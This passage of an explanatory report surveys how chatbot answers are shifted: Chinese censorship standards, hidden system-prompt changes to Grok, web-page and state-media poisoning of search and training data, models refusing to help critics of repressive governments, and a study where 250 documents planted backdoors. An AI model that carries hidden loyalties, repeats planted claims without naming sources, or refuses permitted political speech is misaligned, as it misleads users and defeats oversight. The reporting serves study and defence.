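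Governments can put pressure on AI companies informally, as the US administration has with its attacks on "woke AI", or through law, as China has. China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public in mainland China to generate content that upholds "core socialist values". They forbid content that incites subversion of state power, undermines national unity or harms the country's image. A service that could sway public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register with the authorities.

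A technical standard from February 2024 turns these principles into a test with set pass rates. A developer must keep a bank of at least 500 questions that its model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of them. The developer must also keep at least 500 questions that the model should not refuse, including some on China's political system and history, and here the model may refuse no more than 5%. So a developer can't satisfy the regulator by having its model avoid politics altogether, because the model has to give acceptable answers on some political subjects. A similar national standard took effect in November 2025.

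In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to Chinese and American models. DeepSeek refused 36% of them and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32%, while OpenAI's GPT models and Meta's Llama refused fewer than 3%. When the Chinese models did answer, their replies tended to be shorter and less accurate. Responses differed more between Chinese and American models than between questions asked in Chinese and in English. This suggests that the developers' own choices matter more than the censored Chinese-language text, including state media, that models learn from. It isn't proof, because the companies also train on different collections of text. Newer models have since replaced those in the study.

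A September 2025 NIST evaluation examined what the models say when they don't refuse. It found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading narratives favoured by the Chinese Communist Party as the American models in the comparison. NIST is part of the US government, a rival of China's, and it chose which narratives to count, so the exact ratio deserves some caution. The direction of the difference agrees with Pan and Xu's findings.

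Users can spot censorship by an app's filter more easily than censorship trained into a model's weights. In January 2025, people using DeepSeek's app watched it write an answer on a forbidden topic and then erase it. Wired's reporters also ran a DeepSeek model on their own computer, where the app's filter did not apply, and its displayed reasoning included a note to avoid mentioning events such as the Cultural Revolution. Anyone who downloads a model, including foreign companies that build products on it, also gets the censorship in its weights. They can try to remove it by retraining the model. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released a version of a DeepSeek model that it had retrained to answer on about 300 censored topics.

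China's requirements for chatbots are public, so few people who know the rules are deceived when a Chinese chatbot gives no answer about Tiananmen Square. But a student in another country who uses a homework tool built on a Chinese model may get a fluent answer and not realize that something has been left out.

### Changes that nobody has caught

These cases prove that one employee could change what Grok told everyone before dawn on a Wednesday, and that an owner could shift its answers over a summer with a few sentences. They don't show how often this happens, because the public knows only about the changes that weren't successfully hidden. Walls could read the February instruction, Howard could watch Grok 4 search for Musk's posts, and the July posts were too vile to miss. The slower drift came to light only because reporters asked the same questions for months and Musk had announced what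 he was trying to do.

Someone more careful would avoid each of these mistakes, for instance by training the change into the model, which leaves no prompt to read. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a paper presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, reports that researchers can already train models to favour a particular person or organisation in ways that survive audits limited to questioning the model. No one has found such a change in a chatbot that the public uses. The companies also have good reasons not to try, since a leak could cost them far more than most slants could earn.

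The May 2025 incident came closest to going unnoticed. If Golbeck is right about the mistake, the person who made the change meant Grok to talk about "white genocide" only when asked about South Africa. Had that worked, most people who asked would have taken the reply for Grok's ordinary answer.

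## Can outsiders change the answers by publishing on the web?

Everyone in the last section had some power over the company behind the chatbot, because they owned it, worked for it, paid it or governed the country where it did business. Most people who want to change a chatbot's answers have no such power, but they can publish a web page and hope the chatbot finds it. Publishing a page costs almost nothing, and in 2026 a reporter showed that it can change a chatbot's answers within a day.

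### How a web page becomes an answer

Less than two weeks before the November 2026 US midterm elections, NPR reporters asked ChatGPT which House candidates in Michigan's 4th Congressional District cared about affordability. The model can't have learned much in pretraining about a campaign still under way, so ChatGPT turned the question into web searches. The model then wrote its reply largely from passages in the few pages that the software picked from the results.

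A chatbot's answer loses much of the information that a page of links provides. Someone looking at the links can see who published each result, and may notice that one looks odd or contradicts another. The chatbot's user gets a single reply in an even, competent tone, with the publishers named only in small links that, according to the Reuters Institute's figures, most chatbot news users don't regularly open.

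So anyone who gets a page into the handful that the model reads has a good chance of shaping the reply. This is hard on most subjects. A new page on rent control, for example, competes with decades of journalism, government reports and economics papers. It is much easier in a data void, where a new page has little to compete with. The concept of a data void comes from research on search engines, and Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, apply it to chatbots that search the web.

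People using an ordinary search engine can often tell when they have hit a data void, because the results are few and strange. A chatbot's reply reads much the same whether the model used a dozen good pages or a single bad one, unless the reply mentions how little the model found.

Some data voids already exist, such as a race for county office that no newspaper covers. People can also create them by inventing a subject, since no reputable outlet will have written about it.

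### The hot-dog champion

Thomas Germain, a technology journalist at the BBC, tried this on himself in February 2026. He told Scientific American, in *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, that he had been tipped off that changing what ChatGPT or Google's AI tells other people could be as easy as publishing a blog post, and that people were doing it all over the internet.

A technology journalist spent 20 minutes writing an article for his personal website, which gets little traffic, that ranked the best technology journalists at eating hot dogs. He put himself first, citing a South Dakota championship he had made up. Some of the others he ranked were invented, and the rest were real journalists who had agreed to take part. According to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026), Gemini, the AI summaries above Google's search results, and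 ChatGPT were all confidently repeating his claim within a day, but Claude did not.

Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* points out that Google's data showed no one searching for the subject, so Germain's article had no competition. This limits what can be learned from the test. It would have been far harder to persuade the same chatbots that he had won an Olympic medal, because many other pages list the medallists. Still, the chatbots' only evidence was an article Germain had written in praise of himself, and three of the four products repeated its claim without a caveat. Claude's result suggests that a system can do better, though it is one result from one test.

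Germain's *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI* reports that a growing number of people have worked out the trick, and companies now sell a respectable version of it. Generative engine optimisation, or GEO, means publishing material designed to make AI systems cite or recommend something. It grew out of search engine optimisation, the craft of getting a page to rank well on Google. Miller (2026), in *AI Manipulation*, counts more than 50 companies in the trade and gives a forecast that the market will grow from about $1 billion in 2025 to more than $17 billion by 2034. Market forecasts of this kind tend to run high, and Miller, who studies information warfare, has been warning about GEO, but the companies and their customers exist.

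In China, sellers openly offer GEO tools on the shopping sites Taobao and JD.com. The Cipher Brief's *AI summaries are susceptible to manipulation* reports prices from about $520 to $4,765 for three months. One provider it cites told Chinese state media that it had more than 200 clients and could guarantee a place in the top three on any AI platform, though a seller's guarantee is little evidence of how well the service works.

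Much GEO is ordinary marketing. A company that describes its sunscreen clearly on its own website, so that a chatbot can find the facts, deceives nobody, but praising the sunscreen on a forum under an invented customer's name is deceptive. Hannah Perry of the British think tank Demos told Euronews that the industry works on user-written sites such as Reddit, Quora and Wikipedia. Once a chatbot has summarized both kinds of material as "users recommend", the person asking can't tell them apart.

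Google has since changed its written spam policies. The version it enforced with its June 2026 update classes attempts to "manipulate generative AI responses" as spam (McKaye, 2026, *Retrieval poisoning isn't a spam problem*). Google called the change a clarification of its existing practice, and there is no evidence that Germain's article prompted it. McKaye, a technology blogger, welcomes the rule but thinks Google can hardly enforce it, because the underlying problem is that AI systems treat whatever they fetch as reliable.

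Google can demote a page as spam only if it recognises it as spam, and Germain's page looked like any other journalist's personal site. The giveaway was that the championship didn't exist, which a spam filter cannot detect. The rule also covers only Google's own services, so a page that Google demotes may still turn up in another company's chatbot.

### Two election websites

Answers about elections are open to the same kind of influence. Ian Duncan and Kevin Schaul of The Washington Post tested how often chatbots rely on the Ballot Brief, the one-man election site built largely with AI tools. In their results from 30 October, quoted in Werdmuller (2026), *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude*, ChatGPT cited the site in 22% of its answers to questions about the election, and Microsoft's Copilot cited it in 75%. Claude at first relied on established voter guides from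 nonprofits, but by the Post's second round of tests it was often linking to the Ballot Brief too.

The Post also found mistakes on the site. It credited Senator Jon Husted of Ohio with supporting a bill that passed before he took office, and Copilot repeated this to the reporters. The site also merged two California candidates named Robert Garcia into one person and listed the wrong committees for several House members.

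Werdmuller, who writes about technology and journalism, is alarmed that the owner, Ben Torres Ezrick, used to be chief marketing officer at Rumble, which Werdmuller calls far-right. But the errors the Post listed don't lean in any obvious direction, and they look like the result of software writing thousands of profiles that nobody checks. The Ballot Brief's owner wanted chatbots to cite him, and they did, but by the test in the first section that doesn't count as shifting their answers. Copilot's 75% worries me because few people would have to cooperate if he or a later owner wanted to introduce a slant.

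The Michigan question led ChatGPT to a slanted site. According to NPR's *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (2026), the chatbot put the Democrat Sean McCann at the top of its answer, credited him with the "most detailed published affordability plan" and linked to a site named the Kalamazoo Beacon. The site's code describes it as reporting on Kalamazoo and southwest Michigan and labels its items as news articles, but all 16 stories it had published were about McCann.

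Ten such "local news" sites each promote one Democrat in a competitive House race. VisionHeight, a digital security firm, identified them as part of a group of 37. The rest promote candidates, mostly Democrats, for other federal, state and local offices. NPR could not find out who runs the sites. The House Democrats' campaign committee denied involvement, as did JoAnna Mendoza, one of the candidates. McCann did not respond. Renée DiResta, who studies online influence campaigns at Georgetown University, told NPR that campaigns will naturally try to get their message into chatbots' answers, but that posing as a news outlet is deception.

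This case meets all three conditions for a shifted answer, assuming that the unknown owners wanted chatbots as well as people to read the sites. A voter who opened the Beacon might quickly have seen through it, but the chatbot's single line gave voters no reason to visit the site. The line may also have been accurate. Somebody had published 16 articles about McCann, so his plan may really have been the most detailed one that ChatGPT found. A model that compares candidates using whatever text it finds will produce more in favor of the one with more text, so the answer can be slanted even if every sentence is true.

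### Propaganda written for machines

Governments can publish on a much larger scale. The best-known example is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites with no connection to the old Soviet newspaper. According to The Decoder, its 150 domains published about 3.6 million articles aimed at 49 countries in 2024. The sites carry almost no original material. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) explains that they republish content from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers.

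The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit that studies disinformation, found the sites so awkward to use that it suspected they weren't meant for people. In February 2025 it proposed that the network was mass-producing text for language models to pick up, a practice it named LLM grooming. Models might learn the text in training, which the next section covers, or find it when they search the web.

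Reporters at the German public broadcaster NDR reached a similar view of the network's German edition. Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty*, a Czech account of their work, says that the German edition had published more than 800,000 articles in three years and that 80% of its sources were Telegram channels. By June 2026 the site was publishing about 100 articles a day, down from an average of roughly 700 implied by the three-year total. The operators may have lost interest or moved their effort elsewhere.

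Leaked documents obtained by Bloomberg show that a second Russian operation explicitly planned to influence AI systems. They come from the Social Design Agency, a Russian firm under US, British and EU sanctions for its influence campaigns. Lautman's *Russia Is Trying to Groom AI Into Repeating Its Lies*, citing Bloomberg, reports that the firm's "Project 2026" included imitations of Wikipedia, fake think tanks that recycle real research, and reference sites built for AI developers to collect. For Armenia's June election, the firm proposed a Wikipedia-like site with invented criminal allegations against the prime minister, Nikol Pashinyan. For Germany, it described more than 200,000 web pages and set monthly quotas for influencing AI systems. International Intrigue's *How to poison a chatbot* suggests that the firm is interested in Germany because the country is rearming.

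The papers establish the firm's intent, since it wrote that it wanted to change what AI systems answer. They are poor evidence that it succeeded, because a contractor has to impress whoever pays it. Alyukov and colleagues note that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets. Lautman, who takes the threat very seriously, also calls the effect an open question.

### What the audits found

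Since early 2025, researchers have studied whether outsiders can change chatbots' answers by publishing on the web. They put questions to the chatbots and count the answers. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, ran the first widely reported audit. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) lists ChatGPT-4o, Claude, Meta AI, Gemini and Copilot among the chatbots involved. Alyukov's team then tested NewsGuard's conclusion with its own study design.

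In *Talking points*, Maristany de las Casas (2025) looked at Russian state sources more broadly for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research group on extremism and disinformation. *GEO for Geopolitics*, by Miller, Perry and Devine for Demos, studied material from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, which poses as a human rights group. Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary force, founded the group, which the US and the EU have sanctioned.

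Two larger or more recent audits appeared in the autumn of 2026. For *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the Global Disinformation Index (GDI) chose subjects that it knew lacked mainstream coverage. The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence (StratCom) in Riga published the largest audit, *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), which collected answers about Latvia's parliamentary election.

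| Audit | What the researchers asked | Systems | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025, in The Decoder | About false claims that the Pravda network spread | Leading chatbots, including ChatGPT-4o, Claude, Gemini and Copilot | 33.5% of answers repeated the claim, 48.2% debunked it, 18.2% were inconclusive |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13 English prompts based on Kremlin claims; 416 answers | ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot, Grok-2 | 5% supported the claim; 8% cited Pravda sites |
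| Maristany de las Casas, October 2025 | Neutral and loaded questions about the war in Ukraine, in five languages; 300 answers | ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, DeepSeek | 18% cited sources tied to the Russian state |
| Miller and colleagues, July 2026 | About 50 claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, in three languages; 3,000 answers | GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4.20, Mistral Small 3.2 and a Claude model | 16.6% endorsed the claim or treated it as legitimate; 30.9% discussed the subject with no warning about the source; 52% rejected the claim |
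| NDR, 2026, in Centrum.cz | 30 questions | Several chatbots | 2 answers cited Pravda sites |
| GDI, October 2026 | About contested or false claims with little or no mainstream coverage; 128 answers per model | Claude Sonnet 5, Mistral Large | 70% (Claude) and 71% (Mistral) repeated the claim |
| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues, November 2026 | Questions about the Latvian election; 18,263 answers | Claude, Gemini, OpenAI Search, Google AI Overviews | Cited sources that hostile states own or influence in 34.6% of Russian, 9.8% of English and 4.0% of Latvian answers |

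The results run from 4% to 71%, and most of the spread comes from the way the researchers set up their tests.

### Citing a claim and endorsing it

Some of these percentages are the share of answers that linked to a propaganda site, while others are the share that agreed with it. Alyukov and colleagues measured both. Of their 416 answers, 34 referred to a Pravda site, but only four used it to support a false claim. Of the other 30, about a third presented the Pravda site as one source among "conflicting reports", and just one stated plainly that the site was a source of disinformation.

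GDI's headline figure also shrinks if it includes only answers that presented the contested claim as true. Claude and Mistral repeated the claim about equally often, but Claude presented it as true in 28% of those cases (about 20% of all its answers) and Mistral in 48% (about 34%). One question was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which GDI says never happened. Mistral answered yes. Claude attributed the claim to the Russian Defence Ministry and added that it had found only Russian state media reporting it and no independent confirmation, which gives readers accurate information about the evidence.

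The StratCom figures count only citations, and the researchers found the answers generally factual, so the 34.6% is not a rate of falsehood. They worry instead that readers didn't know whose material they were getting. Defence24's *Russia did not need to take over artificial intelligence* reports that of 773 answers that drew on selected Russian state outlets, only 42 named the outlet in the text.

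### Ordinary questions and loaded ones

The wording of a question matters nearly as much. Maristany de las Casas wrote three versions of each question. For example, a neutral version asked whether Ukraine was having trouble recruiting soldiers, and a biased one asked when Ukraine would surrender, given its recruitment problems. In the third, labelled malicious in the study, a supposed journalist demanded examples of Ukraine grabbing men off the street. Russian state sources appeared in 11% of answers to neutral questions, 18% for biased ones and 24% for malicious ones.

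StratCom saw the same effect with milder wording. For questions asked in Russian, 80% of answers about discrimination against Latvia's Russian speakers cited at least one hostile-state source, compared with 56.7% of answers about minority-language rights.

Someone who asks a chatbot for proof that Ukraine kidnaps recruits already wants a particular answer, so supplying it confirms a prejudice more than it misleads. Neutral questions are therefore a better test of whether answers have shifted, but few of the audits report them separately. *Haversack of RAG*, a combative post on the security blog flyingpenguin, objects that the Demos researchers wrote leading questions about made-up stories and then reported the answers as a public threat. It also recalls that NewsGuard confirmed to the Swiss newspaper NZZ that a chatbot only had to agree with the falsehood in a question to be counted as failing.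 NewsGuard didn't release its full list of prompts, so outsiders can't work out what the 33.5% figure would have been with more neutral ones.

People do ask leading questions, so the complaint about Demos is only partly fair. Someone who has just seen a lurid story on social media will probably type it in much as they saw it, and half of the answers would have corrected them. The Demos figures apply better to that person than to someone asking about the war in general.

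### Language

The largest gap in the table is between languages, and it has led to the sharpest change of opinion, that of StratCom director Jānis Sārts. In September 2026, he told a Latvian magazine that someone had most likely poisoned language models on purpose ahead of the election. bb.lv's *При запросах о выборах в Латвии ИИ на русском чаще опирается на* (2026), a Russian-language report of the interview, gives his reasons: Russian propaganda influenced about 40% of answers in Russian but very few in Latvian, and a similar test in another country had not shown the same pattern.

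The full study, two months later, suggested otherwise. Citations of hostile-state sources did not rise as the election approached, as they would be expected to if a campaign had targeted it. In a comparison with Sweden's 2026 election, 20.9% of answers in Russian cited such sources, against at most 0.6% in Swedish, English, Arabic or Somali. The Pravda network, the obvious suspect, accounted for only 44 of the 4,531 citations of hostile-state sources. The assistants mostly cited the Russian Foreign Ministry, the state outlet Sputnik, Ruwiki (a Russian alternative to Wikipedia) and long-established Russian-language sites. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues conclude that the difference came mainly from how the assistants choose sources, and that Latvia's Russian-language media made it worse.

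The Russian state has published heavily in Russian for decades, so a search in Russian finds a great deal of its work without anyone having to tamper with anything. Most of these answers therefore fail the test for shifted answers, since the Foreign Ministry publishes under its own name. The concealment happens later, when the assistant leaves out the name. That looks like carelessness by the operator, but a Russian-speaking voter in Riga is no better off than if it were deliberate.

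Centrum.cz describes a small 2025 test by the researcher Ihor Samokhodskyi that also supports the language effect. The Chinese model DeepSeek answered accurately in English and Ukrainian but used Kremlin terms in two of its seven Russian answers. ISD found little difference between English, Spanish, French, German and Italian, but it did not test Russian.

### Different models, different days

Two careful audits disagreed about which chatbot is worst. In ISD's test, ChatGPT cited the most Russian sources and Gemini the fewest. In StratCom's test a year later, which used Russian-language questions about Latvia, Gemini cited hostile-state sources in 57.5% of answers, Claude in 41.4%, Google's AI Overviews in 20% and OpenAI's search in 16.8%. The models had changed by then, and the tests also differed in language and subject. A ranking from any one of these studies probably isn't much use after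 a few months.

The companies raise a related objection. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply to Demos that the study used a model that has since been retired and was available only to developers, not in ChatGPT. Mistral distinguished its raw models from its finished product, which has extra checks built in. Both points are reasonable, so the Demos rates may not describe what the public saw. But businesses build their own chatbots on developer models, and their customers get whatever those models produce.

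Chance also affects the answers, so two people who ask the same question on the same evening could come away believing opposite things. When GDI put the Volnoye question to Mistral eight times, some answers stated as fact that the village had fallen, some attributed the claim to Moscow, with or without a caution, and some reported finding no evidence for it.

### Grooming or gaps?

Alyukov and colleagues argue that data voids explain the Pravda citations better than manipulation does. Three of their 13 prompts were about broad claims that reputable outlets had widely debunked, and none of the 96 answers to those prompts cited a Pravda site. All 34 citations came from narrow prompts, either NewsGuard's or ones that the researchers had matched to specific Pravda stories about biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia. They reason that if grooming worked, Pravda links would appear in answers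 to all kinds of questions. They recommend better coverage of neglected subjects and warn that exaggerating the threat gives the Kremlin publicity.

This is good evidence that the network has not corrupted chatbots in general, but weaker evidence that nobody is manipulating their answers, because filling a void is itself a way to manipulate an answer. Pravda's stories about laboratories in Armenia fill a void partly because reputable outlets have no reason to cover laboratories that aren't doing what Pravda alleges. Alyukov and colleagues accept that people can create voids artificially. Grooming and data voids are competing explanations if "grooming" means changing what a model has learned. When a chatbot searches the web, both terms describe the same event, in which a publisher fills a gap in what the search engine can find.

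The StratCom results don't fit the data-void account well either. Hostile-state sources appeared most often on well-documented subjects, in 54.3% of answers about history, language and minorities and 52.9% of those about parties' positions. A lot of the material on these subjects is in Russian and comes from one side. There seem to be at least two separate problems. Chatbots repeat invented stories because nobody else has written about them, and they treat an established state press as one more news source. Publishing better articles would help with the first problem but less with the second, where better articles already exist.

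It is uncertain whether the Demos results belong with either. The flyingpenguin post argues that the researchers never established whether the models found the foundation's pages by searching or remembered them from training. The answers cited 437 different links, which searching explains more easily, though memory isn't ruled out. Demos also treated a page setting that lets machines quote text without limit as a sign that the foundation was trying to attract AI systems. But according to the post, a common website plugin turns this setting on by default, and Demos's own page announcing the report has it, so the setting is weak evidence of intent.

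### Half a million answers a month

None of these audits shows how many people see such answers, because researchers wrote all the questions. The American Sunlight Project's *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* tries to fill the gap for the European Union. It arrives at 504,060 "Russian-influenced" answers about Ukraine a month, by way of four estimates:

1. The number of visits to chatbots for news. The project took the share of people in each country who use chatbots for news, from the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey, multiplied it by the population and counted one visit a month for each person.
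2. The share of those visits that concern Ukraine, which it took from the popularity of Ukraine as a search topic on Google Trends.
3. The number of answers per visit, from a study of how many prompts people type in an average chatbot session.
4. The share of those answers that Russia has influenced. This is ISD's 18%.

The project's figures imply that about 4% of Germans, or some 3.4 million people, use chatbots for news, and that they make as many visits. For Germany, the project estimates 126,710 Russian-influenced answers a month. If these are 18% of all answers on Ukraine, the total is about 704,000, or roughly one for every five visits. The same calculation for the whole EU gives 2.8 million answers on Ukraine a month.

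The 18% is the weakest part of the estimate. It is an average over equal numbers of neutral, biased and malicious questions, but two-thirds of Europeans who ask about Ukraine probably don't ask biased or malicious ones. Using ISD's 11% for neutral questions lowers the total to about 308,000. A more serious problem is that ISD counted every answer that cited a source tied to the Russian state, which would include an answer that quoted the Foreign Ministry in order to contradict it. The test therefore does not show that all the answers it counted were "Russian-influenced".

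Another error makes the total too low. The project assumes one visit a month per person, but the Reuters Institute asks about weekly use, so a person in its figures presumably visits at least four times a month. Correcting only this would bring the total to about two million. The project acknowledges the undercount, so it calls its result a conservative baseline. The Google Trends step could be wrong in either direction. Trends shows how popular a subject is compared with other chosen subjects, so Ukraine's share depends on what the researchers compare it with, and people may not ask chatbots about the same things they look up on Google.

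A reasonable estimate is that EU users get between a few hundred thousand and a few million answers a month about Ukraine that cite Russian state sources, but nobody knows how many of those answers mislead anyone. Alyukov and colleagues suggest that the companies publish aggregated data on how people use their chatbots. This could quickly narrow the range by showing how often people ask the kinds of questions the audits rely on.

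## Can answers be changed through a model's training?

The audits in the last section mostly tested chatbots that search the web. When these chatbots repeat a false claim, anyone can open the page it came from. LLM grooming also has a slower form, in which models learn propaganda from their training data. There is little sign that the Pravda network has managed this, but governments with much larger publishing operations seem to have influenced models this way without trying to.

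If a chatbot takes a claim about rent control from a bad web page, a tenant can follow the link to the source, and the operator can drop the page from its search results to improve later answers. A claim the model learned in training has no link, because what the model learned from one document is mixed with what it learned from millions of others. The developer has no easy way to find out which documents are responsible, and it can't simply delete the claim from the model. It can train a new model without those documents, which is slow and expensive, or train the existing model further and hope that this overrides the claim.

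Training is a poor way for outsiders to change a model's answers quickly. Someone who publishes a page today doesn't know whether any developer will collect it, whether it will get past junk filters, or whether it will affect a model released months later. Germain, by contrast, had his hot-dog result within a day. Training better suits people who work for the developer and institutions that publish so much that models can hardly avoid learning from them.

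### State media in the training data

States that control their press are the largest such institutions. Waight, Yang and colleagues ran six studies of these states' effect on models (*State media control influences large language models*, Nature, 2026).

The broadest study compares 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of its national language. A model's Thai answers, for example, should therefore reflect the Thai press more than its English answers do. The researchers asked four GPT and Claude models the same political questions in English and in each national language, translated the answers, and had a model judge which answer in each pair was more favorable to the country. The less press freedom a country had, the more often the answer in its own language was the more favorable one. For the countries with the freest press, the two answers were about equally favorable,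 or the one in the national language was slightly less so.

This is a correlation, and countries with little press freedom differ from the rest in many other ways. The other five studies therefore focus on China, where the researchers could trace the text itself. They started with 530,694 newspaper articles that followed government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought. They searched for the same wording in CulturaX, a large open collection of web text for training models. About 3.1 million of its Chinese documents, or 1.64%, matched. Among documents mentioning particular political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%.

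Waight and colleagues report that the matching documents outnumber those from Chinese Wikipedia's own site by 41 to 1. The ratio was 12 to 1 when they used a similar method to search for text copied from Wikipedia, which is a fairer comparison. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. The rest were on other sites that had picked up the wording, so a developer who blocked official sites would remove few of the matching documents.

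The researchers couldn't search commercial models' training data in the same way, so they tested what the models had memorised. They gave GPT and Claude models the first half of 20-word phrases typical of state media. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of them nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed phrases common on the Chinese web. It is hard to see how they could do this unless the phrases were in their training data.

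To test whether such text changes a model's answers, the researchers took Llama 2, an open model from Meta that had seen very little Chinese, and trained it further on one of three sets of Chinese documents: scripted news, other state-controlled news on similar topics and dates, or ordinary web text. All three made its answers about China more favourable, scripted news most of all. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answer in Chinese was more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, as did the one trained on 64,000 web documents. The one trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that "China is a democratic country". The effect also appeared in Japanese and, more weakly, in Korean, both of which share some characters with Chinese.

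This experiment shows cause and effect, but only for one model under unusual conditions. Llama 2's training included little other Chinese text to offset the scripted articles, and the articles came last, when new text tends to have the most influence. The authors say they don't know how closely this resembles commercial training.

In the last two studies, the researchers looked for the same pattern in products that people use. They asked GPT-3.5 about Chinese politics in both Chinese and English, and nine research assistants compared the answers without knowing which was which. The assistants judged the answer to the question asked in Chinese more favourable to China 75.3% of the time. On questions that weren't about China, the figure was 52.8%, close to chance. When a model judged the answers instead, the figure ranged from 68.8% for Claude Sonnet to 88.2% for the larger Claude Opus. The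 pattern also held for questions that real users had typed into ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites.

| Study | When the researchers ran it | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| State media text in an open training collection | March and April 2024 | Descriptive |
| Phrases that commercial models have memorised | January 2025 | Descriptive; the authors infer that the models saw the text in training |
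| Adding state media text to Llama 2 | March to September 2024 | Causal, for this model |
| Chinese and English questions | November 2023 to May 2024 | Causal for the effect of language; correlational for the effect of state media |
| The same test with real users' questions | September 2024 | As above |
| 37 countries | January and February 2025 | Correlational |

Researchers can vary the language of a question but not what a company trained its model on. Chinese speakers might write more warmly about China than English speakers do even without state control. The comparison of 37 countries is the best answer to this objection, because national pride alone would presumably favour the home language in free countries too. Waight and colleagues accept that no single study is decisive but argue that state control of the media best explains the results of all six.

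Every commercial model in these studies was available by May 2024, so the authors repeated three of the studies on models current when the paper came out in May 2026 and reported the results on a companion website. In *Model Audit*, all nine models tested, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, still gave more favourable answers in Chinese about Chinese leaders and institutions. According to *Cross-National Audit*, the link with press freedom also persists.

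The old and new figures aren't strictly comparable. Most of the comparisons now use several models as judges, and questions that a model refused in either language are dropped, which removes more than a fifth of the questions for Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro. *Memorization Evidence* reports that newer models complete more of the state media phrases, but only the newer models were told to continue the text without comment, which could explain part of the increase.

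A test that compares a model's answers across languages will miss a slant that is the same in all of them. DeepSeek V4 Pro's Chinese answers about China were judged more favourable to China than its English ones in only 59% of comparisons, but the English answers themselves call China's political system a "whole-process people's democracy". *Cross-Model Audit* compared the models with one another and found DeepSeek V4 Pro the most favourable to China in both languages.

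Most of this doesn't count as shifting answers by the test in the first section. The Chinese state shaped its newspapers to influence their readers, and Waight and colleagues think the effect on models has so far been unintentional. They worry that governments will now see a reason to influence models on purpose. State outlets are well placed to do this because they rarely charge for access, while papers such as the New York Times are suing to keep their articles out of training data.

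The effect is probably strongest in languages with little other text. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which presents 118 million state media articles, finds that state media makes up as much as 17.8% of Uyghur web data. Waight and colleagues expect other institutions to have similar influence if they publish a lot, repeat the same phrases and dominate a small language. They found signs of this in how models describe different countries' vaccination schedules, so the same mechanism can also spread sound public health advice.

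### Refusing to criticise governments

A model can also favour a government by declining to help its critics. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tested this in ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The Board is an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions about what people may post.

Its researchers asked the models for protest flyers and critical poems about governments and leaders. Suzor's *An Export We Don’t Want*, an article by a Board member, lists Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey as the repressive states in the sample, and Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States as the permissive ones. On average, the models refused 34% of requests about the repressive group and 14% of those about the permissive group. The researchers sent the requests from Australia to systems hosted mainly in the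 United States, so the repressive states' laws didn't apply to the person asking.

Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's law against insulting the monarchy when asked for a flyer criticising the country's king. Some models' replies referred to a policy against criticising named leaders when the subject was Xi Jinping or the Saudi crown prince, but the same models wrote the flyer about Donald Trump or King Charles. The Board found no sign of such a policy and warns that a model's account of its own behaviour is not reliable evidence.

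The Board says it cannot determine the cause, which could be biases in the training data, the interaction of the many methods developers use to shape a model's behaviour, deliberate restrictions, or some combination. Another of its results suggests that the models hadn't simply absorbed these governments' propaganda. When they did give an opinion, they were more likely to recommend supporting the permissive governments. They were also more likely to advise against protesting in repressive states, but mostly because protesters there face danger and prosecution. That looks more like caution learned in post-training than admiration learned from state media. However, a company that had quietly agreed to protect a government could produce the same refusals, and the person who wanted the flyer couldn't tell which was the cause.

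### What 250 documents can do

The text that Waight and colleagues traced got into training data because it was widespread. Data poisoning means adding text to training data on purpose to change a model's behaviour. Researchers used to assume that a poisoner needed to supply a fixed share of the data, and even 0.1% of a large model's training data is an enormous amount of text.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The researchers, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models saw more than 20 times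 as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

The documents planted a backdoor that made the model continue in gibberish when a prompt contained a particular phrase, but write normally otherwise. In smaller experiments, the team made a model switch from English to German and made chat models comply with harmful requests they would otherwise have refused. Here too, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data.

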